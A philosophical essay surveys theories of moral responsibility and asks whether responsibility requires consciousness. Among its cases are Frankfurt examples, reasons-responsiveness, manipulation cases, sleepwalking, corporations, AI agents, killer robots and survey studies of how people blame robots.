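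This works for the assassin but not for a Jones who knows about Black, because this Jones expects to kill Smith himself whether or not Black intervenes. One could reply that shooting Smith under Black's control would not be Jones's own act. Beckers's general scheme allows this reply because it makes responsibility depend on whether agents believed they could have avoided being responsible, and on whether they had control over the action. But Beckers assumes that this control is present, so the scheme does not explain what Jones would lose if Black intervened.

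Some philosophers deny that Frankfurt's example is coherent. Robert Kane and David Widerker pointed out that Black must know in time what Jones will choose. If some earlier sign guarantees the choice, the example assumes that the choice is determined, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If no sign guarantees it, Jones can still choose differently at the last moment. The formulas do not address this dispute. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set free will aside and assume that agents always have a choice.

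### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza accept Frankfurt's conclusion. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they argue that responsibility depends on the process that actually produced the action, and on how that process would have responded to other reasons. They call the process a "mechanism", but they mean something like ordinary deliberation, as opposed to hypnosis or an irresistible urge.

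The process must meet two conditions. First, it must let the agent recognise reasons for acting otherwise, including some moral ones, in a pattern that an observer could understand. Second, it must let the agent react to such reasons, so there must be at least one possible situation in which it would lead the agent to act otherwise for a good enough reason. Suppose Jones would have put the poison away if he had learned that his daughter was going to share the drink. If he also meets the first condition, he is responsible for poisoning Smith. Black does not affect this, because Black's interference is not part of how Jones actually decided.

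This is still a counterfactual account, but it tests the process rather than whether the agent could have avoided the outcome. It resembles condition 2 of the Halpern-Pearl definition, since both keep Black idle while something else changes. Black is also much like a fink, the device that cuts the power to a wire as soon as a conductor touches it. Defenders of dispositions had already dealt with finks by asking what a thing would do if nothing interfered with it.

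However, the answer depends on how we describe the process. If we describe it as "deliberating with Black in the background", it would lead to Smith's death whatever reasons Jones had, so Jones is not responsible. If we describe it in complete physical detail, down to every belief Jones had at the time, learning about his daughter would make it a different process. "Ordinary deliberation" gives the result that Fischer and Ravizza want, but so would many other descriptions between these extremes, and these can give different results in other cases. Suppose a man steals because he is drunk. Seeing a policeman would have stopped him if he were sober, but perhaps not while he was drunk, so whether he meets the conditions may depend on whether drunkenness is part of the process.

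Fischer and Ravizza acknowledge that they have no general rule for identifying the relevant process and rely on people's intuitions about when two processes are of the same kind. This is a weakness in an analysis of responsibility, because those intuitions may already reflect a view about who is responsible.

Alfred Mele objects that Fischer and Ravizza's account makes it too easy to count as reactive to reasons. He imagines a man with such severe agoraphobia that he has not left his house for ten years and will not go next door for his daughter's wedding. The man would leave if the house caught fire, so he can react to one reason for going out. He also understands that the wedding is a reason to go out, so on this account he seems to be responsible for missing it. Fischer and Ravizza think that a process that can react to one reason can react to any, but the agoraphobic man is a good reason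 to doubt this. Requiring a reaction to every sufficient reason would be too strict, though, since it would excuse anyone who knowingly does wrong out of weakness.

### The manipulation argument

Someone whose decision process responds well to reasons might still not be responsible if someone else designed that process. Derk Pereboom argues for this in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) with four cases in which Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In every case, Plum deliberates, recognises moral reasons and would sometimes act on them.

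In case 1, neuroscientists control Plum's states from moment to moment, making him reason selfishly. In case 2, they program him at the start of his life and then leave him alone. In case 3, his community trains him so rigorously as a child that he grows up to reason in the same way. In case 4, Plum has an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier events determine everything he does. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in case 1, and argues that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him responsible. If so, Plum is not responsible in case 4, and reasons-responsiveness is not sufficient for responsibility.

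Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process be the agent's own. The agent must have come to see himself as the source of what he does and as a fair target for attitudes such as resentment. He must also have formed this view from appropriate evidence, so manipulators cannot simply implant it. In case 1, Plum has presumably never taken responsibility for the process, which neuroscientists control from outside. It is less clear that the condition excludes case 2, because a Plum whom they programmed at birth would grow up, see the effects of his actions and face other people's reactions like anyone else.

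This condition makes responsibility depend partly on history. Swampman is an agent from the start under Kenton and colleagues' definition, but he would have had no chance to take responsibility for how he deliberates, so he would not yet be responsible for anything.

Michael McKenna resists the argument by starting from case 4. He argues that if Plum really has all the abilities of an ordinary person in that case, it is not obvious that he lacks responsibility in case 1, however strange his situation. This reply is consistent, but it requires giving up an intuition that many people find strong.

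Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) look for a difference in causal structure between manipulated and ordinary agents. They argue that the source of an action is the earlier variable whose link to the action would hold across the widest range of changes in the circumstances. In Mele's example, a goddess called Diana creates a zygote because she knows that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain action thirty years later. If she had foreseen different circumstances, she would have made a different zygote so that the action still followed. Her plan is therefore more tightly connected to the action than anything about Ernie. Nothing in an ordinary person's past adjusts to circumstances in this way, so Deery and Nahmias conclude that ordinary people can be the sources of their actions even if determinism is true.

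The proposal takes the combination of robustness and sensitivity that others use to identify agents and applies it to manipulation. It also implies that Ernie's responsibility depends on whether somebody planned his life, even though a man with the same body, upbringing and thoughts could have arisen without a plan. Pereboom anticipates replies of this kind by replacing the manipulators with a machine that forms by chance and has the same effects on Plum. If Plum still seems not to be responsible, the absence of a planner cannot make ordinary people responsible. Fischer, by contrast, thinks Ernie is as responsible as anyone else, because Diana's plan does not change how Ernie deliberates.

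## Whether moral responsibility requires consciousness

The measures of causation and blame in the previous section do not include what the agent feels. How blameworthy an agent is depends on what it expected, and reasons-responsiveness depends on how it would have reacted to other reasons. A system could arguably meet both conditions without feeling anything. Some philosophers conclude that responsibility does not require phenomenal consciousness, while others think these accounts omit what makes blame appropriate. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the traditional view that a responsible agent is a person and that being a person involves free will and phenomenal consciousness.

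### Three kinds of responsibility

In 1996, the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability. David Shoemaker added a third, answerability, in 2011.

- The act is attributable to Clara if it expresses her character or values. We can then judge her by it, for instance by calling her nosy.
- Clara is answerable for the act if it reflects her judgement about what she had reason to do. We can then sensibly ask her to justify it.
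- Clara is accountable for the act if other people may hold it against her. Her flatmate can then resent her, demand an apology or move out.

A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A mother may still love a son who has betrayed her, although she sees no good reason to. Her love reflects something about her character, but it makes little sense to ask her to justify it. Shoemaker also argues that psychopaths may not be accountable for their cruelty, even though it is attributable to them.

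Consciousness could therefore be necessary for some kinds of responsibility but not others. Accountability is the kind most likely to require it, because it involves resentment and guilt, which are feelings.

### The sleepwalking defence

Early one morning in May 1987, Ken Parks drove to his mother-in-law's house, stabbed her, and then went to a police station with his hands cut. His trial revealed that he had been sleepwalking, and the court acquitted him of murder. Hatcher (2022) points out in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness* that it is easy to blame Parks before learning that he was asleep and much harder afterwards.

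Parks seems to lack all three kinds of responsibility. The attack did not express his values, he had no justification to give, and resentment seems inappropriate. But sleep affected him in several ways at once. He could not use his knowledge of who the woman was, could not control himself normally, and may have had no experience of what he was doing.

The case more clearly supports the view that responsibility requires access consciousness than the view that it requires phenomenal consciousness. Some sleepwalkers report after waking that they had dream-like experiences. If Parks had been dreaming, he would have been phenomenally conscious during the attack, but most people would still excuse him. He seems to be excused because he did not know what he was doing.

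### Moral agents without minds

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) separates moral agency from both consciousness and responsibility. Floridi and Sanders use three criteria for being an agent:

1. Interactivity: the system changes its state in response to a stimulus.
2. Autonomy: the system can change its state without a stimulus.
3. Adaptability: the system can change the rules by which its state changes.

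Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer chooses to describe. An agent's actions are morally good if they respect some threshold and evil if they don't. For example, suppose a hospital program sets patients' drug doses and adjusts its own rules as results come in. If the threshold is the maximum safe dose, the program is good as long as it never exceeds that dose, and evil if it ever does. Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality" and extend it to animals and organisations.

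Their adaptability resembles the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require of an agent, but is weaker. A program that rewrote its rules at random would be adaptable, even though the changes would not depend on the effects of its actions.

Floridi and Sanders also use "accountable" in an unusual way. They call an agent morally accountable for a good or evil action if it is the source of that action, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. So Parks was accountable for the killing but not responsible for it. This agrees with the court, but only because their definition of responsibility requires mental states.

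Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that it makes no sense to identify something as a moral agent without also evaluating it as responsible. Floridi and Sanders think Véliz is confusing two tasks. Identifying which system is producing a harm can be useful, because someone can then repair it or switch it off. But this gives no one a reason to resent the system, so being accountable in this sense is much closer to being a cause than to being accountable in Watson's sense.

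Calling programs moral agents could also hide the responsibility of the people who make them. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* replies to Floridi and Sanders by comparing two levels of abstraction. A program may look like an independent agent to users who cannot see its rules, but its designer can see the table of rules that controls it. If the program cannot modify that table, it is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

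### Corporations

A more familiar example is the corporation, which people hold responsible although it probably feels nothing. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and has the control it needs to choose between them. Parks faced a significant choice, in a sense, but he failed the other two conditions while he was asleep, so we can use them to excuse him without referring to feelings.

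A group's decisions can differ from what any member thinks, which is one reason to hold the group responsible and not just its members. In Pettit's example, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
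|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the employees vote only on the conclusion, they unanimously reject the measure. If they vote on each reason and let those results decide the conclusion, they adopt it, although each of them thinks it is a mistake. If someone then suffered because of the decision, each employee could truthfully say that they had opposed it. The group could still be held responsible, since it had accepted all three reasons.

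In 2018, List argued tentatively that group agents lack phenomenal consciousness. If he and Pettit are both right, something can be responsible without feeling anything. However, corporations contain conscious people. Semler (2025) observes in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a defender of the consciousness requirement can reply that the group is an agent only because its members are conscious. A company with no conscious members would be a better test, but it is much less clear that anyone could blame such a company.

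Corporate accountability is harder to explain than corporate answerability. A board can justify a company's decisions, but the people who feel ashamed of those decisions are employees. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that some corporations can have guilt of their own, in the sense that matters for moral agency. For example, a company that has polluted a river might admit that it did wrong, compensate the victims and change its procedures, and keep doing so even when this is expensive. Whether this counts as guilt depends on whether guilt requires a painful feeling.

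### Awareness of what one is doing

Levy (2014), in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, argues that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of some of the facts that give the act its moral significance. To be conscious of a fact in this sense, a person must be able to retrieve it easily for use in reasoning, and it must already be guiding what they do. This requirement does not obviously involve feeling. Volkov (2016), in *The “Consciousness Thesis” and Moral Responsibility in Neil Levy’s Research*, explains that Levy is referring to information that affects behaviour and that the agent can report.

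The awareness Levy requires is much closer to access consciousness than to phenomenal consciousness. Block's imaginary superblindsighter, who knows what is in front of him without any visual experience of it, could meet Levy's condition. If he knew only in this way that a cyclist was there and drove into her on purpose, he would be aware of the relevant fact.

Levy argues that without consciousness, people lack the control that responsibility requires. He follows the global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its different systems. Unconscious information, he argues, can interact with only a few of a person's other attitudes, and the behaviour it produces is inflexible. A sleepwalker like Parks can drive a car, but he lacks the necessary control because nothing he knows about the person in front of him can stop him.

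Levy's argument relies on two controversial scientific claims. Hatcher cites Chandra Sripada, who denies that flexible control requires such wide integration of information, and Liad Mudrik and colleagues, who deny that only consciousness makes integration possible. If a system without consciousness in Levy's sense could integrate information just as well, his argument would give no reason to excuse it.

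Hatcher also gives a counterexample in which Zac steals a bag that he believes belongs to a poor widow. In fact she is rich and has thrown the bag away. Levy agrees that someone like Zac could be blameworthy. But suppose Zac's real motive is an unconscious wish to impress his dead father, who admired boldness, and the thought of the widow's poverty only makes the theft harder for him. That thought doesn't guide him, so he fails Levy's condition, yet he still seems blameworthy.

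Hatcher therefore requires only that the agent be conscious of a reason that could have moved him, and act either because of that reason or in spite of it. Zac takes the bag in spite of what he believes about the widow. If taking it also signals a sniper to shoot the mayor, and Zac is unaware of this, he is not blameworthy for giving the signal. Parks was not conscious of any suitable reason, so he is not blameworthy for the attack.

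Hatcher bases this requirement on the idea that blameworthiness involves a kind of control that only persons have. But he uses the word "conscious" as a placeholder, so the requirement could be for either access or phenomenal consciousness. His cases do not obviously settle which is needed. Zac would seem just as blameworthy if his belief about the widow had no feeling attached to it, as long as he could use it to decide what to do.

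George Sher denies that moral responsibility even requires awareness. In *Who Knew?* (2009), he describes Alessandra, who leaves the family dog locked in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. The staff greet her with a complicated story of misbehaviour and unfair punishment, which she spends several hours sorting out. Sher thinks she is to blame, although she does not think of the dog during that time.

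A defender of the awareness requirement can blame Alessandra for something she did knowingly, such as leaving the dog in the car. But she expected to be back in a few minutes, so that choice may have been reasonable. Sher instead traces the lapse to the attitudes and traits that make her the person she is. He can therefore excuse Parks, whose sleepwalking presumably did not come from his character. This link to character is a weaker basis for accountability than for attributability, because people may reasonably see Alessandra's forgetfulness as a fault and still doubt that she deserves to suffer for it.

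If Levy is right, people are responsible less often than we usually assume, as Caruso (2015) suggests in the title *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*. But neither Levy nor Sher gives a reason to excuse a machine because it has no feelings. A machine could meet Levy's condition by using and reporting the relevant facts, and Sher does not require awareness at all.

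### Knowing what pain is like

Véliz argues that moral agents must be sentient, by which she means able to feel at least pleasure and pain. She begins with philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically and functionally identical to people but have no experiences. A zombie could give to charity or betray a friend, and its behaviour would look just like ours. Véliz accepts that we can imagine such a creature, but not that it would be a moral agent. Her main argument goes roughly as follows:

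1. Moral agents must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, an agent must understand the reason and care about it.
3. Understanding and caring about harm require some experience of pleasure and pain.

Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, because it has never felt pain. It clearly is responding by a counterfactual test, since it would have stayed where it was if she had said she felt nothing, and it would have moved faster if she had screamed. The dispute is therefore about whether such a pattern of responses is enough to count as responding to her reason.

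Véliz also claimed in 2021 that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with reasons. This no longer seems right as a claim about behaviour, since GPT-4 changed its advice about aspirin when a user told it that an ambulance was on its way. Véliz could answer that the message was only another input, but the same could be said of what the woman tells the zombie. The argument therefore has to rely on the absence of feeling, not on an inability to change behaviour.

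Semler directly opposes the third premise. People have both a first-person and a third-person concept of pain, and they use the third-person one to think about others. An agent that had never felt pain could know that others want to avoid it, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is usually wrong. We judge it wrong to make an octopus suffer although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like. Similarly, someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that another person is one.

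Véliz does not require people to have felt every kind of pain, so these examples do not refute her. She thinks some experience of pleasure and pain is enough to make sense of the rest. Semler replies that a small amount of experience does not let us understand much else. If Mel has been sad occasionally, she should not claim to understand severe depression on that basis, so her own sadness cannot explain her grasp of why depression matters.

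This reply isn't entirely convincing. Mel may not learn from her sadness what depression is like, but she does learn what it is for a state to feel bad. She might need that general idea before anything she learns about depression could matter to her in the right way. People born unable to feel physical pain are the closest we have to a real test. They can presumably understand that it is wrong to hurt others, but they still feel fear and grief, so they have the minimum that Véliz requires.

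Véliz agrees with David Hume that an agent needs sentiments as well as beliefs to be moved to act morally. Semler accepts that an agent needs desires, but points out that many modern followers of Hume define a desire by what it does, not by how it feels. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything, and a system could desire other people's well-being in the same way. Semler admits that the case for moral understanding without consciousness is partly speculative, because no such being exists, but argues that the burden of proof now lies with those who think feeling is necessary.

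Whoever is right about this, sentience does not explain the verdict on Parks. He knew what pain felt like and had all the capacities that Véliz requires of a moral agent. A sentience requirement determines which beings can be responsible. We need a further condition, such as awareness, to explain why a sentient being is not responsible on a particular night.

### Punishment and guilt

Other arguments concern what happens to the agent after the act. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma holds that moral agency consists of two capacities, choosing freely and knowing right from wrong. His definitions of these capacities don't mention consciousness, but he argues that accountability presupposes it, because praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel states such as pride and shame.

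Robert Sparrow used a similar argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He asked whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He rejected the first two because neither would control what a sufficiently autonomous machine did. He rejected the machine because a responsible party must be something we can punish, and nothing counts as punishment unless its target can suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Véliz agrees about punishment, and compares locking a robot in a cell to theatre.

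Being punishable is not quite the same as being blameworthy, though. A murderer who dies before the police find him can no longer suffer, but he is still to blame for the murder. Sparrow could reply that the murderer was able to suffer when he acted. But if the ability to suffer is required because punishment has to hurt, Sparrow would have to explain why having that ability at the time of the act matters.

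Punishment may not have to cause suffering either, if making the offender worse off is enough. *Artificial Persons* (2026) reports an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini that some AI systems may have well-being without phenomenal consciousness, because leading theories of well-being and mental states together imply it. For example, if well-being consists of getting what one wants, one could punish a system by frustrating its desires. However, most of the work that *Artificial Persons* surveys is about whether we can wrong such systems. Whether they can be to blame for wronging us is a separate question, since adults can wrong babies but cannot blame them.

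A better argument for the consciousness requirement starts from blame itself. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson argued that to hold people responsible is to be open to feeling resentment, indignation and similar attitudes towards them. Resentment alone does not show that the wrongdoer must have feelings, because it is the victim who feels it. Guilt is different, because it belongs to the wrongdoer. Andreas Brekke Carlsson proposed in 2017 that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty. This gives an argument with three steps:

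1. An agent is blameworthy, in the sense of being accountable, only if it deserves to feel guilty.
2. Feeling guilty is necessarily painful, and the pain is part of what a wrongdoer deserves.
3. Nothing can deserve a pain that it could never feel.

If all three are true, a being that cannot feel anything is never accountable. This applies even to a zombie that always apologises and makes amends, because the argument does not assume that unfeeling machines misunderstand morality or behave badly. Björnsson and Hess could not answer it by describing how a corporation performs the functions of guilt, because the wrongdoer deserves the suffering itself. The argument also gives the right result for Parks, who could feel guilt and may have felt terrible when he woke up, but did not deserve to.

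The first two steps are open to doubt. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon treats blame mainly as a change in how we are prepared to relate to someone, such as ceasing to trust them, because of what their act shows about their attitude to others. On such a view, wrongdoers need not deserve to suffer. Pereboom denies that anyone deserves to suffer for what they have done, but he thinks that some other practices of holding people responsible can continue. Semler concedes that the case for nonconscious moral agents will not convince people who think emotions are central to responsibility.

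Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to accountability. A nonconscious system might still act on its own values and give its reasons when asked. We could then criticise its judgement and ask it to justify itself, without thinking that it deserved to feel bad. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler argues that we would still have reason to reserve certain decisions for humans, because nonconscious agents would lack feelings and have a different moral status from ours.

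### Whom people blame

Philosophers often appeal to intuitions about what is blameworthy, so it matters whether other people share them. For *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) recruited 614 people in the United States online and kept the 513 who passed an attention check and did not answer too quickly. Each participant read one version of a story in which Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater.

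The twelve versions differed in three ways. Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season made many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed. Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, each from 1 to 7.

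The table gives each factor's effect size as a partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. This is the share of the variation in people's answers that the factor accounts for, after setting aside what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Effect on wrongness | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | 0.189 | 0.219 |
| Whether anyone came to harm | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Human, company or robot | 0.001 | 0.038 |

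How much participants blamed Jarvis depended far more on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution than on whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. They blamed the company about as much as the human. They blamed the robot somewhat less, except when it did not know about the pollution and no harm followed.

Oddly, people tended to blame the robot less when it caused harm than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after a real harm, people look for a human who is truly responsible. But the evidence for this pattern is fairly weak, because the difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not know (p = 0.078). The study also did not confirm an earlier finding by Bertram Malle and colleagues that people blamed robots more than humans for certain harmful decisions.

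Stuart and Kneer tested whether participants who said that the robot "knew" about the pollution meant it only figuratively. They asked participants to rate four descriptions: that Jarvis knew, that he "knew" in quotation marks, that he had information and that he was aware. If participants had meant it figuratively, they should have preferred the more cautious descriptions for the robot, but they did not.

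In 2024, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen published a study based on Sparrow's example of the autonomous weapon, with participants from the United States, Japan and Germany. People in all three countries were fairly willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. Véliz had warned that blaming machines would excuse the people behind them.

These studies show that many people will apply the language of blame to machines, but they leave open whether people think responsibility is possible without feeling. *Guilty Artificial Minds* did not tell participants whether the robot had feelings, and some may have imagined a conscious robot like those in films, especially as the story called it "he".

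Other evidence suggests that people do care about consciousness of some kind. Hatcher describes a study by Joshua Shepherd (2015) in which a character who is blind in part of his visual field punches someone standing there. Participants were less inclined to blame him than in a normal case. But someone who does not consciously see his victim usually lacks both the experience and the usable information, so this result is ambiguous in the same way as the Parks case.

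A better experiment would vary the robot's feelings and its information separately. One story could describe a robot that feels pain and distress but has no information about the pollution, and another a robot that has the information but feels nothing. Researchers could also ask separately whether the act reflects badly on the robot, whether the robot should have to justify it, and whether it deserves to suffer. Even a clear result would only show how people use the concept of responsibility, and they could be wrong about which things it applies to.

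### What would decide the question

Whether moral responsibility requires consciousness depends on whether a functional capacity, defined by what it enables a system to do, could fill every role that consciousness plays in responsibility. Such a capacity could probably provide awareness of the facts, since access consciousness is already defined functionally. Whether it could provide an understanding of harm is disputed. It would not be enough for a system to deserve guilt if guilt must hurt and a system could have all the functions of guilt without the pain.

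Some philosophers hold that consciousness itself consists of functional capacities. If so, zombies are impossible, and any system with all the relevant capacities would be conscious, so a consciousness requirement would not exclude it. The requirement makes a difference only if a system could have every capacity that responsibility needs and still feel nothing.

If a system without experiences could behave just as a conscious agent does, no test of its behaviour could settle whether it is responsible. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) makes this point about philosophical zombies. We may have good grounds for treating a system as the owner of its actions, but a critic can still insist that only a being with experiences is a complete moral agent. Observation alone cannot resolve this dispute, because it is about what responsibility is.

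Imaginary cases can at least show which role of consciousness people are relying on. In each case below, an agent lies to someone to get their savings, and it reasons and behaves exactly like an ordinary person throughout. The cases differ only in when the agent can feel anything.

| Case | Before the lie | During the lie | After the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug removes a woman's feelings for an hour | Feels | Does not feel | Feels |
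| A man permanently loses his feelings the next day | Feels | Feels | Does not feel |
| A machine gains feelings the next day | Does not feel | Does not feel | Feels |

If the woman is accountable, accountability does not require feeling anything while acting. If the man is still accountable after losing his feelings, it does not require being able to suffer now either. The machine can feel guilt afterwards, but it had never experienced harm when it lied. Someone who blames the woman and the man but not the machine probably agrees with Véliz that moral understanding depends on having felt something. Someone who blames the woman and the machine but not the man is more likely to think that blame requires a target who can suffer.

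To defend the requirement, its supporters could answer Semler's challenge by explaining why knowing that pain is bad is not enough to understand wrongdoing, and what a little first-hand experience adds. Otherwise, they would have to show that accountable agents deserve to feel pain. Their opponents would need to explain accountability without appealing to suffering, while still distinguishing blaming a system from repairing it, as we do when we adjust or replace a faulty thermostat without blaming it.
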